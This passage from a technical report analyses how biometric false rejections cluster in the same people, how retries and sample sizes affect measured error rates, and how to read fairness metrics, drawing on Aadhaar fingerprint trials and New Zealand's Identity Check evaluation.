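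The third column uses people's true rates, which a tester never sees. Observed results exaggerate concentration because some people are unlucky. If everyone has a 5% failure rate and makes ten visits, the tenth of people with the most failures will still account for about 40% of them. With one visit each, that tenth will account for all of them. A tester can correct for this by identifying the worst tenth on half of the visits and measuring their share of the failures on the other half. If they were only unlucky, their share will fall to about 10%.

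The beta distribution can also fit badly when some people never succeed, such as a man with no usable fingerprints on a fingerprint-only system. The fitted curve may represent them as people who fail only most of the time. It is safer to report the number of people who failed on every visit as well as ρ.

### A trait or a circumstance

A high ρ shows that the same people keep failing, but not why. The cause may be a lasting trait, such as a tremor, or a lasting circumstance, such as an old phone or a job that wears down the fingers. Repeat visits alone will not separate trait from circumstance, because the person brings the same phone each time.

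To separate the effect of the person from the effect of the phone, the tester has to change one and keep the other. Suppose a bank customer almost always fails a selfie check on her own phone, while her colleague almost always passes on his. The tester can ask them to swap phones for several visits.

| Customer on colleague's phone | Colleague on customer's phone | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | Her phone |
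| Fails | Passes | Something about her |
| Passes | Passes | Her face and phone in combination, or something about her home, such as the light |
| Fails | Fails | More than one cause |

A larger test can have every participant use several devices on several days. If the same person has failures on different devices, that suggests a trait of the person, while failures on one device across many users suggest a problem with the device. Harvey's fingerprint study came close to this design, so its evidence for lasting traits is stronger than evidence from running several algorithms on one set of recordings.

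People can't easily swap jobs, so a tester could instead compare a bricklayer's fingerprints before and after two weeks' holiday, or compare him with other bricklayers of his age. Asking people about their work is less reliable. Harvey's volunteers reported whether manual work or chemicals had affected their fingers. Of the 29 worst fingers, 15 belonged to people who reported light exposure, about twice as many as expected, while two belonged to people who reported heavy exposure, slightly fewer than expected. Harvey suspects that the categories were not objective enough.

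The remedy depends on the cause of the failures. A customer with a tremor may need a different sensor or a way to prove her identity without biometrics. If the phone is at fault, the supplier may be able to fix the software for that model, which would help everyone who owns one. A bricklayer might enrol a less worn finger. Enrolling him straight after a holiday could lead to more failures, because once he returned to work his worn fingers would have to match a record of healed ones.

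Laboratory tests often unintentionally remove conditions that stay the same for a user in the field, such as which phone she owns. In dim light, one of the liveness checks that Howard and colleagues tested rejected about a third of people on average across three phones, but about two-thirds on the worst phone. A customer at home uses only her own phone, so if it is that model, she can expect to be rejected about two-thirds of the time in dim light.

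## Predicting failure when people try again

The usual argument for not worrying much about false rejections is that most systems let users try again. In their 2019 study for NIST, Grother and colleagues write that in access control with cooperative users, "false negatives can be remedied by users making second attempts", though elsewhere they qualify this with "often" or "usually". A second attempt will normally help someone who blinked or was still walking during the first. But the study compared stored photographs, so it did not measure how often second attempts succeed, or for whom.

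### The assumption behind the argument

The argument assumes that attempts are independent, so if each attempt fails with probability *p*, the probability of *k* failures in a row is *p*^*k*. One person's attempts are seldom independent, as in the earlier office gate example. The size of the error in *p*^*k* depends on how failures are spread across people.

Suppose 95% of people fail on 1% of their attempts and the other 5% fail on 60%. The average failure rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 60%, or 3.95%. The table shows how many of 100,000 such people would have failed every attempt so far.

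| Attempts | Predicted if attempts are independent | Easily recognised people (95,000) | Hard-to-recognise people (5,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,950 | 950 | 3,000 |
| 2 | 156 | 10 | 1,800 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.1 | 1,080 |

If attempts were independent, 0.006% of people would fail three times. The true figure is 1.08%, about 175 times as high, and nearly all of the people who fail three times are in the small group.

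In this example, retries still cut the overall failure rate by almost three-quarters and practically eliminate failure for the large group. They also reduce the failure rate for hard-to-recognise people from 60% of transactions to 21.6%. But raising a rate averaged over both groups to a power gives the wrong prediction, because the people who make a second attempt are no longer an average sample.

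### A formula for repeated failure

Real users seldom divide into two neat groups. If their personal failure rates follow the beta distribution from the previous section, with parameters *a* and *b*, the chance of failing *k* attempts in a row is a product of *k* fractions:

*a*/(*a* + *b*) × (*a* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 1) × … × (*a* + *k* − 1)/(*a* + *b* + *k* − 1)

Each fraction is the chance of failing an attempt after failing all the earlier ones. The fractions grow because every failure is evidence that the person is hard to recognise. With a mean failure rate of 4% and a ρ of 0.3, *a* is about 0.093 and *b* is 2.24. The first three fractions are then 4%, 33% and 48%, and the chance of failing all three attempts is their product, about 0.63%. If the attempts were independent, the chance would be 0.0064%, about a hundredth of that. Even a ρ of 0.1 would raise it to 0.12%.

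The model is also useful outside biometrics. *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1* (2021) uses it to estimate how often firearms examiners make mistakes, assuming that each examiner has their own probability of error.

The chance of failing two attempts is *p*² + ρ(*p* − *p*²) however personal rates are distributed, so a tester does not need the beta distribution for two attempts. Beyond two, the shape of the distribution matters more with every attempt. The two-group example has a ρ of about 0.44, and a beta distribution with the same mean and ρ predicts that 1.13% of people will fail three times, close to the true 1.08%. For ten failures in a row it predicts 0.26%, almost nine times the true figure of 0.03%, so measuring three attempts does not justify using the beta formula to predict ten.

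The ρ in this calculation has to come from attempts within the same transaction. A ρ from visits on different days would underestimate how often a retry fails, because it leaves out temporary causes that last from one attempt to the next.

### A year of monthly use

Suppose the same 100,000 people must use the system once a month to collect a pension, with three attempts each time. The hard-to-recognise people fail all three attempts 21.6% of the time, so they are locked out in an average of 2.6 months a year. About 95% of them will be locked out at least once in a year, compared with about 1 in 83,000 of the easily recognised people, so most people never notice a problem.

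If failures were independent, we would expect 74 lockouts a year, almost all affecting different people. The actual number is about 12,960, and all but about one affect the same 5,000 people.

Even 2.6 months may be too low, because the calculation assumes that a hard-to-recognise person has an independent 40% chance of success at each attempt. Suppose instead that success depends entirely on the state of the person's skin that day, and the skin is too dry on 60% of days. The first attempt still fails 60% of the time, but whenever it fails, the second and third fail too, so the person loses 7.2 months of the year. First-attempt records look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers need records of complete transactions from the same people on several days.

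Differences between users can also grow over time. ISO/IEC notes that some systems adapt a person's reference record after each successful verification. This should help the record keep up with an ageing face or finger, but someone the system rarely accepts will get few updates.

### India's fingerprint trials

India's national identity programme, Aadhaar, provides some of the best evidence on retries. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) records each resident's ten fingerprints and both irises. Residents can later prove their identity with a fingerprint when they collect a benefit or open a bank account. UIDAI ran fingerprint trials between January 2011 and January 2012 and published the findings in March 2012 as *Role of Biometric Technology in Aadhaar Authentication*.

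Presentation slides published by NIST summarise the trials. UIDAI ran eight trials across the country with about 50,000 people, in field conditions and on the live network. To compare the equipment more closely, UIDAI had about 3,000 people each use all 27 combinations of scanner and software being tested.

Fingers differ in how worn they are and how well the operator captured them at enrolment, so the trials began with a search for each person's best finger. Sadhwani, Yang and Wein (2014) describe the procedure in *Analyzing Personalized Policies for Online Biometric Verification*. The system captures all ten fingers again, one at a time, with up to three attempts each, and compares the new prints with the enrolment record. It labels each finger green, yellow or red by its score, then ranks the fingers. The table gives the resulting false rejection rates at a false accept rate of 1 in 10,000.

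| | One attempt | Up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Best finger | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Two best fingers combined | 1.5% (estimated) | 0.7% |

Two extra attempts with the best finger halved the rejection rate. If attempts had been independent, the rate would have fallen to about 0.012%, so the actual rate was about 200 times that. In the beta model, this corresponds to a ρ of about 0.62.

A stricter threshold could explain part of the shortfall. If the testers kept the false accept rate at 1 in 10,000 for the whole transaction, they must have tightened the threshold when they allowed three attempts. But if the attempts were independent, each would have to fail 29% of the time to produce a three-attempt failure rate of 2.47%. A modest change of threshold is unlikely to have raised the single-attempt rate that far from 4.94%.

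These rates also leave out the people with the worst fingerprints. Best-finger detection classed 93.63% of people as suitable for verification with one finger, 4.50% as needing two, and the remaining 1.87% as unsuitable for fingerprint verification. Sadhwani and colleagues confirm that the error rates exclude this last group. If everyone in it would have failed, the rejection rate after three attempts would be 4.3% instead of 2.47% with one finger, and 2.6% instead of 0.7% with two. These are upper limits, because some of them might have been accepted.

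The slides do say that the achievable accuracy is for 98.2% of the population, and they recommend iris recognition to include the rest. That qualification can get lost when the figure is quoted. Usha Ramanathan, an academic and activist who has written critically about Aadhaar, quotes UIDAI's report as promising 99.3% accuracy with two fingers and up to three attempts. Counting the excluded people as failures would lower that to 97.4%. (She also quotes 96.5% for one finger, a percentage point below the figure in the slides.) UIDAI had enrolled 200 million people at the time of the slides. If the trial population was typical, about 3.7 million of them were unsuitable for fingerprint verification however often they tried.

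The results also make the equipment look better than it was overall, because the averages cover only 14 of the 27 combinations. The analysis dropped the 13 that did worse than average. An operator using one of those 13 would have started from a higher rejection rate.

According to Ramanathan, the report also found the best accuracy among people aged 15 to 60. Identity Week's *UIDAI denies age is a factor in authentication* reported that UIDAI's chief executive later told India's Supreme Court that failure rates were slightly higher only for fingerprints and only above age 70. Neither statement shows whether retries help older people as much as younger ones, which a pension office would need to know.

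### What makes the next attempt better or worse

In UIDAI's trials, the failure rate fell from 4.94% with one attempt to 2.47% with three. More people will get through in three attempts than in one even if nobody learns anything, so the fall is not evidence for UIDAI's conclusion that people learn to place their fingers properly over several attempts. Such learning is still plausible, especially for people who had never used a scanner before.

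Field logs can mislead in the opposite direction. In the two-group example, 3.95% of first attempts fail, then 46% of second attempts and 60% of third attempts. The rate rises because the easily recognised people leave after their first success, while each person's own failure rate stays the same. Someone reading the log might wrongly conclude that users were getting tired or careless. To measure the effects of practice or fatigue, a tester has to ask everyone to make all three attempts, including those who succeed on the first.

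ISO/IEC lists feedback and instruction among the factors that affect performance. For example, people who can see their fingerprint on a screen can correct how they place the finger. If the screen shows only "try again", they have to guess what went wrong, and many will repeat it. The effect of practice also fades, so someone who uses a scanner once a month will benefit less from practice than an employee who uses one every morning.

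Switching fingers usually helps more than trying the same finger again. In the UIDAI trials, using two fingers in one attempt led to fewer rejections (an estimated 1.5%) than three attempts with the best finger (2.47%). On one scanner, a single attempt failed 17.29% of the time with the right index finger and 13.3% with the right thumb, but 1.99% with each person's best finger.

Eight years later, some operators were still not taking advantage of this. UIDAI's *Circular No 09 of 2020* noted that they insisted on the thumb and kept retrying it when it failed. It reminded them that any of the ten fingers was acceptable.

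Trying another finger helps less for the people who have the greatest difficulty. Sadhwani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to UIDAI's results, measuring the spread of scores on a logarithmic scale. Without the 1.87% of people who were unsuitable, the standard deviation was 1.03 between one person's fingers and 0.58 between people. When the researchers added those people as failures, it was 0.12 between fingers and 1.70 between people, which means that people with one bad finger tended to have ten bad fingers. The exact values are uncertain because the researchers had only UIDAI's published summaries and not the individual scores, but the pattern is plausible, since a lifetime of manual work could easily wear down every finger.

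A different biometric is more promising for these people. In a separate trial in Mysore district in 2012, UIDAI tested iris recognition on 5,833 people with eight camera models. According to UIDAI's *Press note for Iris PoC*, accuracy was above 99.2%. More recently, the Indian government told Parliament that UIDAI promotes face and iris recognition for people with worn fingerprints.

A second biometric helps less if people who fail the first are more likely than others to fail the second. Sadhwani and colleagues calculated that choosing the best combination of fingers and irises for each person would reduce false rejections about 5,000-fold compared with their best policy using fingers alone, but their model assumes that a person's fingerprint and iris scores are unrelated. In the British passport trial, disabled participants failed to enrol on all three biometrics about twenty times as often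 as they would have if the failures were independent. Iris scanning may still work for most people with worn fingerprints, but probably for far fewer than the model predicts.

Switching to a different scanner can also help. In July 2012, STQC, India's certification body, tested 36 combinations of scanner, software and supplier on the same group of more than 5,000 residents. Its *Summary of Performance Testing for Authentication Device (Finger Print Scanner) Certification* reports false rejection rates of up to 0.5% for two combinations and above 2% for three. The test did not include impostors, so we can't tell whether the scanners with few rejections were also more likely to accept the wrong person. A rejected user may have a better chance with another make of scanner than with another press on the same one.

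People tire when attempts go on too long. UIDAI prescribed four attempts at capturing a fingerprint during enrolment, but *India's Vanishing Fingerprints Put UID in Question* reports that operators sometimes made 10 to 15, and often had to wipe people's hands or give them lotion. Lotion changes the condition of the skin, so it may well improve the next attempt. Pressing again without lotion leaves the skin as it was, and someone with arthritis may hold the finger less steadily on the tenth attempt than on the first.

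Lockouts limit how many times people can try again. Suppose a phone demands a passcode after five failed attempts, and its owner fails 60% of the time. She will fail all five about 8% of the time, or 28 times a year if she unlocks it this way once a day. For someone who fails 1% of the time, the chance is 1 in 10 billion. A forgotten passcode is therefore a much bigger problem for the first owner. If the system has no passcode or other alternative, a few failed attempts can leave the user without access for the day.

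### The security cost of extra attempts

Impostors can also try again. ISO/IEC defines the false accept rate as the share of impostor transactions that the system wrongly accepts, so the rate depends on how many attempts a transaction allows. If each attempt by an impostor has an independent probability *q* of a false match, the chance of getting in within *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. If *q* is 1 in 10,000, the chance of getting in within three attempts is almost exactly 3 in 10,000.

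Attempts by the same impostor are also correlated, since a face that looks nothing like the victim's at the first attempt will not look like it at the second. Assuming independence therefore usually overstates how much retries increase a random stranger's chance of being accepted, and it also overstates how much they help genuine users.

A close lookalike is more dangerous. A brother who passes 40% of single attempts will get in on 78% of transactions that allow three attempts. An impostor also gets a fresh chance with each new finger, so trying all ten at 1 in 10,000 each would bring the total chance of getting in close to 1 in 1,000.

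An operator who allows three attempts may have to set the threshold for a false match rate of about 1 in 30,000 to keep the false accept rate for the whole transaction at 1 in 10,000. Suppose this stricter threshold raises the failure rate in the two-group example from 1% to 1.2% for most people and from 60% to 65% for the rest. Then 1.37% of people would fail all three attempts, compared with 1.08% at the old threshold. That is still far fewer than the 3.95% who would fail a single attempt at the old threshold.

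At the old threshold, each further attempt lets in fewer people, with 2,140 of the 100,000 getting in on the second, 729 on the third and 432 on the fourth. Each also adds up to 1 in 10,000 to an impostor's chance of getting in. An operator might remove the third and fourth attempts to reduce that risk, but nearly everyone who gets in on them is hard to recognise, so the change would affect almost nobody else. Offering these people another biometric after the second failure may be safer than either keeping or removing the later attempts, provided that the alternative is hard to fool.

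### What to record at each attempt

A tester who wants to predict repeated failure needs a record of every attempt, linked by a code to the person and the transaction. The records for one visit might look like this, with a threshold of 60.

| Attempt | Time | Finger | Result | Score | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9:02:10 | Right thumb | Non-match | 41 | – |
| 2 | 9:02:25 | Right thumb | No usable image | None | User pressed harder |
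| 3 | 9:04:05 | Left index | Match | 72 | Operator suggested another finger |

The attempt numbers let the tester calculate how many people fail once, twice and three times without assuming independence. The finger and the last column show which changes helped. The scores distinguish near misses, which a small correction might fix, from attempts that were far from matching. If several scanners or cameras are in use, the record should also identify the device.

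ISO/IEC recommends that systems automatically log all attempts with their quality and comparison scores, and requires testers to record failures to acquire. It warns that some suppliers' software saves a transaction only if the sample matches. Such software would record only the 9:04 match from the visit in the table, and would have no record of a person who never succeeded.

Operators can lose the same information by combining attempts. Biometric Update's *Aadhaar authentication rate falls to 88 percent* reports that UIDAI counts an authentication as successful even if it took multiple attempts on the same day. This is a reasonable way to measure whether people eventually get through, but it counts a pensioner who came back three times in one day the same as someone who passed in two seconds.

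The reason for each failure matters as much as the count. *Aadhaar Authentication Failure in the Public Distribution System of Andhra Pradesh*, a study of ration shops, points out that UIDAI's error reports did not show whether repeated mismatches came from a badly placed finger, dirt on the scanner or a poor fingerprint. Without this information, an operator cannot tell whether to clean the scanner or offer an iris scan.

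ISO/IEC notes that rejected people tend to make additional attempts, so an average over all attempts gives them more weight. Someone who tries fifteen times counts fifteen times as much as someone who passes immediately. Testers can prevent a few persistent users from dominating the result by calculating a rate for each person first and then averaging those rates.

Finally, the tester needs to record whether each transaction ended with the user being accepted, locked out, sent to another method, or giving up. Someone who gives up after one failure has not been recognised, even though they have not failed three times. If the tester leaves such people out, the failure rate after three attempts will cover only people with the time and patience to make three attempts.

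## Choosing a sample large enough for each group

A complete record of every attempt is of little use if it covers too few people. Suppose a face recognition gate rejects none of 30 younger volunteers and 5 of 30 older ones (17%). Most people would suspect a problem, yet the tester could truthfully report "no significant difference". Under Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, a gap this large would appear 5.2% of the time even if age made no difference, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant only if that figure is below 5%.

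A common formula gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂:

*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Distinguishing a 2% error rate from a 10% error rate takes roughly 135 people per group, and distinguishing 2% from 4% takes about 1,140. Few scenario evaluations recruit that many people from any minority.

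### The rule of three

When nobody in a group fails, the observed rate is zero, but the true rate could be well above it. If the true rate is *p* and *n* people each try once, the chance that nobody fails is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

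*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If a group has no failures in *n* trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true failure rate is approximately 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher than that, the test would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Iyer (2015), a statistician at NIST, considers the approximation satisfactory for about 30 or more trials. With 10 trials it gives 30%, while the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), gives 26%.

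The same reasoning works when a few people fail. The upper bound is about 4.7/*n* after one failure, 6.3/*n* after two and 7.8/*n* after three. To show that a failure rate is below 1%, a tester needs 300 people if nobody fails and about 470 if one person does.

### New Zealand's Identity Check

New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs runs Identity Check, which compares a selfie with the person's passport photograph. The department commissioned a testing laboratory to find out whether the service worked as well for Māori as for other people. BixeLab's *Level B Evaluation Assurance* (2024) reports the results.

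The 148 volunteers all worked for the department and used the service remotely, with up to three attempts each. They reported 45 ethnicities, which BixeLab grouped into Māori (28%), Pasifika (11%) and others (61%). The plan had recommended that 10–30% of the volunteers be Māori with tā moko, traditional tattoos that can cover much of the face, but none took part.

The liveness check failed on 21 of 162 attempts, mostly because of blur, poor light or the angle of the face. BixeLab reports that everyone passed within three attempts, but the published counts are slightly inconsistent, because 141 successful attempts cannot cover the 146 people in the log. One man failed a later step that compares selfies with each other, then passed with help from staff. In a separate test, the matching algorithm produced 2 false non-matches in 220 comparisons between a volunteer's selfie and passport photograph.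 BixeLab concluded that the service was "operating effectively and fairly in usability" across the groups.

BixeLab acknowledged that 148 people was below the 245 specified for measuring matching accuracy, but considered it enough for comparing groups. However, comparing groups takes more people than measuring one overall rate. The next table shows how high the true failure rate could still be, given that nobody ultimately failed the liveness check. The group sizes are approximate because BixeLab reports them as percentages.

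| Group | People | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 148 | 2% |
| Others | 90 | 3% |
| Māori | 41 | 7% |
| *Any group of 30, for comparison* | 30 | 10% |
| Pasifika | 16 | 17% |
| People over 70 | 1 or 2 | 78% or more |
| People with tā moko | 0 | 100% |

The liveness check could therefore lock out one Pasifika user in ten and still have an 18% chance of showing no failures in a test like this with 16 people.

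BixeLab used a chi-squared test to check whether false non-matches were associated with ethnicity, and found no significant association (a p-value of 0.48). But with only two false non-matches, the test had almost no chance of detecting an association. Even if both had involved Māori volunteers, the p-value would have been about 0.07, assuming that each group's share of the 220 comparisons matched its share of the volunteers.

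Similarity scores contain more information than a handful of failures, and a second test found that the distribution of same-person scores did differ between groups (p = 0.007). BixeLab did not consider this a concern at the current threshold, but advised caution about changing the settings. If the camera or threshold later changed, rejection rates could differ between groups too. It would also have been useful to compare first attempts, since 19 people failed at least once.

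### Many attempts by few people

Testers short of volunteers often ask each one to make many attempts. This helps less than the total suggests, because one person's attempts are correlated. Schuckers, Purnapatra and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Methods for Assessing Differences in False Non-Match Rates Across Demographic Groups*, give the formula for the loss. If *n* people make *m* attempts each, the variance of the estimated failure rate is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent attempts, where ρ is the within-person correlation. Dividing the number of attempts by that factor gives the effective sample size:

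effective sample = *n* × *m* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

The table shows what 1,000 attempts are worth if ρ is 0.3.

| People | Attempts each | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 500 | 2 | 769 |
| 200 | 5 | 455 |
| 100 | 10 | 270 |
| 20 | 50 | 64 |

With 100 people and a correlation of 0.3 between each person's attempts, the effective sample cannot exceed 333 (100 ÷ 0.3), however many attempts they make. Schuckers and colleagues ran simulations with correlations from 0.05 to 0.45, chosen to cover earlier estimates. In these simulations, the number of people in each group affected the margin of error more than the number of attempts, the correlation or the failure rate did.

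Suppose 100 people make ten attempts each and nobody fails. With an effective sample of 270, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1.1% on the error rate. A tester who carelessly applied the rule to all 1,000 attempts would report 0.3%. The effective sample size depends on ρ, which can't be estimated from a test without failures, so the tester has to take an estimate from another study. Counting people instead of attempts avoids the need for ρ. Since none of the 100 people failed, the rule gives an upper bound of about 3% on the share of the population who would fail at least once in ten attempts.

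The New Zealand test also shows how reusing people can exaggerate the evidence for a difference between groups. BixeLab compared the selfies with other people's passport photographs and found 123 false matches in 140,140 comparisons, with higher rates for Māori and Pasifika volunteers. The p-value of 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ greatly overstates the evidence for a difference, because all the comparisons came from 220 selfies and 638 passport photographs, and one blurred selfie could have produced many of the false matches. Iyer warns that his sample-size rules lose their mathematical justification when testers reuse enrolled people in this way. The difference may well be real, and BixeLab recommended investigating it.

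Counting fingers as people causes a similar problem. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies biometric login products, allows laboratories to count up to four fingers from one person as separate test subjects. A group of 50 "subjects" could then be as few as 13 people, and when one of a person's fingers fails, the others often fail too.

### Differences that appear by chance

Comparing many groups creates the opposite danger, that chance differences will be mistaken for real ones. Suppose a gate rejects 4% of every group, and a tester recruits 50 people from each of ten groups. There is a 39% chance that at least one sample will have a rejection rate of 10% or more, and a 75% chance that at least one will have no rejections at all. On average, the highest and lowest sample rates will differ by about 8 percentage points.

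In *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, Alsayed (2026) grouped people in a public set of photographs by the first letter of their names. The false non-match rate was 3% for names from A to F and 6% for names from S to Z. A name's first letter shouldn't affect matching, so the difference is probably due to chance. But the study is weak evidence of how large chance differences can be, because its figures are inconsistent. It reports 90% accuracy for a group with error rates of 5% and 3%, which would put accuracy between 95% and 97%.

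Combining traits multiplies the number of groups. In the General Services Administration study, the 13 groups came from five categories of race or ethnicity, two of sex, three of age and three of skin tone. Combining all four traits would give 90 groups averaging 44 people each, and the error bounds that Fatima and colleagues calculated were already wide with 13 groups. But testers can't ignore combinations. In the NPL test of police software, the average for Black people hid a large difference between women and men.

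The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. With 13 groups, a difference counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.38%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. To be 95% confident in the upper bounds for all 13 groups at once, a tester also has to replace 3/*n* with about 5.6/*n* for groups without failures.

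Bootstrapping, which Fatima and colleagues used, is less wasteful when groups overlap. It works only if the tester resamples people and keeps each person's attempts together. Resampling single attempts would treat them as independent and make the margin of error too narrow.

Every correction makes real differences harder to detect. The FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025) shows this trade-off. Its optional test for differences between groups needs 245 subjects, with at least 50 in each group, and requires a false rejection rate below 6% for each of three age groups, two genders and three ranges of skin tone. FIDO used simulations to choose a limit that would seldom fail a product by chance. But if 50 people make one transaction each, a group with a true rejection rate of 8% will pass 23% of the time. More transactions per person would reduce that figure, but by less than the same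 number of transactions from additional people would.

A false alarm usually leads only to another test, but a missed problem leaves users without access. A difference found without correcting for multiple comparisons is therefore a good reason to test again. The tester can recruit new people from the group that showed the difference and make only that comparison, since a chance result will seldom occur twice.

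### What ISO/IEC 19795-10 requires

Part 10 of ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2024) requires a test plan that names the demographic groups, the error rates and the measures of difference, and states how large a difference the tester wants to detect. The plan must also give target sample sizes and the acceptable risks of finding a difference that does not exist (a type I error) and of missing one that does (a type II error). BixeLab, which says it followed the spirit of a draft of the standard, reports a 95% confidence level but gives no target for type II error.

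The standard covers failures to enrol, failures to acquire and transaction times as well as matching errors. Testers must report how the test differs from the intended conditions of use. They should not guess people's ethnicity or gender from the photographs under test, because a distorted lens could affect both the guess and the match, creating a false link between them. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) uses one threshold for all groups, as the standard recommends, and warns that choosing the best threshold for each group makes results look fairer than they are.

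The ISO/IEC standard sets no limit on how much groups may differ, leaving that to regulators and buyers. It lists disabilities, diseases and injuries as relevant but does not discuss them explicitly, which is a serious gap given how badly disabled participants fared in the British passport trial. The standard may change soon. *Biometric performance testing and reporting*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, gives January 2025 as the start of a revision, three months after the standard was published.

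### Choosing a measure of difference

The standard offers several ways to express the difference between groups, and the choice can change which system appears fairer. Suppose two gates have these false rejection rates.

| | Gate A | Gate B |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1% | 8% |
| Group 2 | 1% | 10% |
| Group 3 | 4% | 12% |
| *Difference (highest minus lowest)* | 3 points | 4 points |
| *Ratio (highest divided by lowest)* | 4 | 1.5 |
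| *Gini coefficient* | 0.33 | 0.09 |

The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, is the average gap in rates between all pairs of groups (including each group paired with itself) divided by twice the average rate. It is zero when all groups have the same rate. Gate A is fairer when measured by the difference, but gate B is fairer when measured by the ratio or the Gini coefficient. Yet every group is better off at gate A, where the highest rejection rate is half the lowest rate at gate B.

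If gate A's rejection rate for group 2 rises from 1% to 4%, the difference and the ratio stay the same because they depend only on the highest and lowest rates. The Gini coefficient falls from 0.33 to 0.22, which suggests that the gate has become fairer, even though group 2's rejection rate has quadrupled and no other group's has fallen.

Real systems produce such conflicts too. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2026) tested general-purpose AI models and one model specialised in faces on judging whether two photographs showed the same person. The specialised model had the smallest difference in false match rates between ethnic groups (2 percentage points), but its Gini coefficient was 0.092, compared with 0.059 for a model that performed little better than guessing. At stricter thresholds, the ratios often became very large or undefined because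 some groups had almost no false matches. The same happens in a small test whenever one group has no failures.

Other research from 2026 also advises against relying on one number. The testing company Fime compared 19 measures in *When fairness metrics disagree operational implications for face recognition systems* and concluded that the right choice depends on the type of bias. *Beyond base metric* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) points out that combining many gaps between subgroups into one figure is a modelling decision that researchers often overlook. Öztürk and colleagues, however, cite earlier work in which a Gini-based measure met criteria for interpretability better than its rivals. Such a measure may be useful for screening dozens of algorithms. For an operator choosing between two gates, the error rate for each group, with its upper bound and the number of people tested,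 is more useful than any summary. If the operator also wants one comparison, the difference in percentage points at least shows how many extra people the gate will turn away.

### Planning the groups

Take a pension office that wants to show that a fingerprint system rejects fewer than 5% of each group of its users.

1. Before recruiting anyone, the office lists the groups, including any combinations it has reason to worry about, and writes down the 5% limit.
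2. It calculates the number of people per group. The rule of three gives 60, but only if nobody fails, and a system with a true rejection rate of 2% has just a 30% chance of that. With 240 people, up to six can fail and the upper bound will still be below 5%. The same system then has about an 80% chance of passing.
3. If the office wants to be 95% confident about all its groups together, it applies a correction and recruits more people.
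4. It recruits each group separately. A group that makes up 2% of users would supply 240 people only in a representative sample of 12,000. To get an overall rate, the office weights each group's result by its share of users.
5. It spends its budget on more people before more attempts, but asks some of them to return on other days so that it can estimate ρ.

Some groups are too rare for a large sample. A tester may find only eight people with a particular hand condition, for example. If none of them fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 31%. If four fail, the rate is almost certainly above 19%. A test this small can therefore reveal a serious problem, but it can't rule one out. The tester should report "four of eight" instead of 50%, describe what went wrong for each person and look at the scores of those who passed.

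FIDO let people choose "other" as their gender, as did Fatima and colleagues, but both left these people out of the analysis because there were so few. If they had published the counts, later testers could have added their own, provided that the equipment and conditions were similar. Merging a rare group into a larger one gives a more precise average but may hide the problem that the test was meant to find. The pension office cannot recruit enough people with the hand condition to show that they won't need another way to prove their identity, so it should have one ready on the first day.

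## Checking the estimate against field records

Once the pension office opens, its scanners will record more people in a month than anyone could recruit for a test, and under real conditions. Their log should be useful for checking the test's estimate, but the office needs a failure rate per person, and most logs record requests to a server. A rate taken straight from a log can therefore be far too high or far too low.

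India's Aadhaar is the largest example. Lokmat Times' *Aadhaar, the world's largest biometric ID system with 134 crore users* (2026) reports about 1.34 billion users and more than 170 billion authentications. Its published failure rates range from 0.232% to 49%.

### One month, four failure rates

Much of that range comes from what each figure counts. India sells subsidised food through ration shops, where each household has a ration card. Someone from the household presses a finger on a machine, which sends the print to UIDAI to compare with the enrolment record.

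Suppose 1,000 households are entitled to grain one month. Forty have no Aadhaar number linked to their card, and 20 have stopped coming after earlier rejections. The other 940 go to the shop, where 860 pass the fingerprint check on the first try and 80 fail. Fifty of those 80 pass on the second try, while the other 30 fail three times and go home. Fifteen of the 30 come back another day and pass on the first try, and the other 15 never pass.

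| Unit | Failures | Total | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to the server | 140 | 1,065 | 13.1% |
| Visits (one household on one day) | 30 | 955 | 3.1% |
| Households that tried that month | 15 | 940 | 1.6% |
| Households entitled to grain | 75 | 1,000 | 7.5% |

All four rates describe the same shop and scanner, but only the last includes the 60 households that sent no request. These make up four-fifths of the households without grain.

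### The published figures

Siddharth Sekhar Singh and Ashwini Chhatre of the Indian School of Business report in *Aadhaar Authentication Failure in the Public Distribution System of Andhra Pradesh* that the state's ration shops tried to authenticate 3.77 million cards between 1 and 16 December 2017. Authentication failed for 94,030 cards, or 2.5%. The rate was 5.2% in the worst district, YSR Kadapa. *Aadhaar enabled Public Distribution System in Delhi* (Singh and Chhatre, 2018) reports 19,482 failures among about 1.55 million cards in March 2018, or 1.3%.

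In the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Failure Rate of Biometric Authentication* (2018), a minister told parliament that the biometric had matched in 90.9% to 95.0% of transactions, depending on the year. UIDAI gave the Supreme Court a higher failure rate, 12%, for government services alone, according to Biometric Update. The success rate for government services had fallen since 2013 while the rate for private services such as banks had improved, so a national average does not show how often authentication fails for people collecting benefits. UIDAI also gave the court failure rates of 6% for fingerprints and 8.54% for irises, according to Chinmaya IAS's *The benefits being projected in Aadhaar's name are not backed*, a reposted opinion article.

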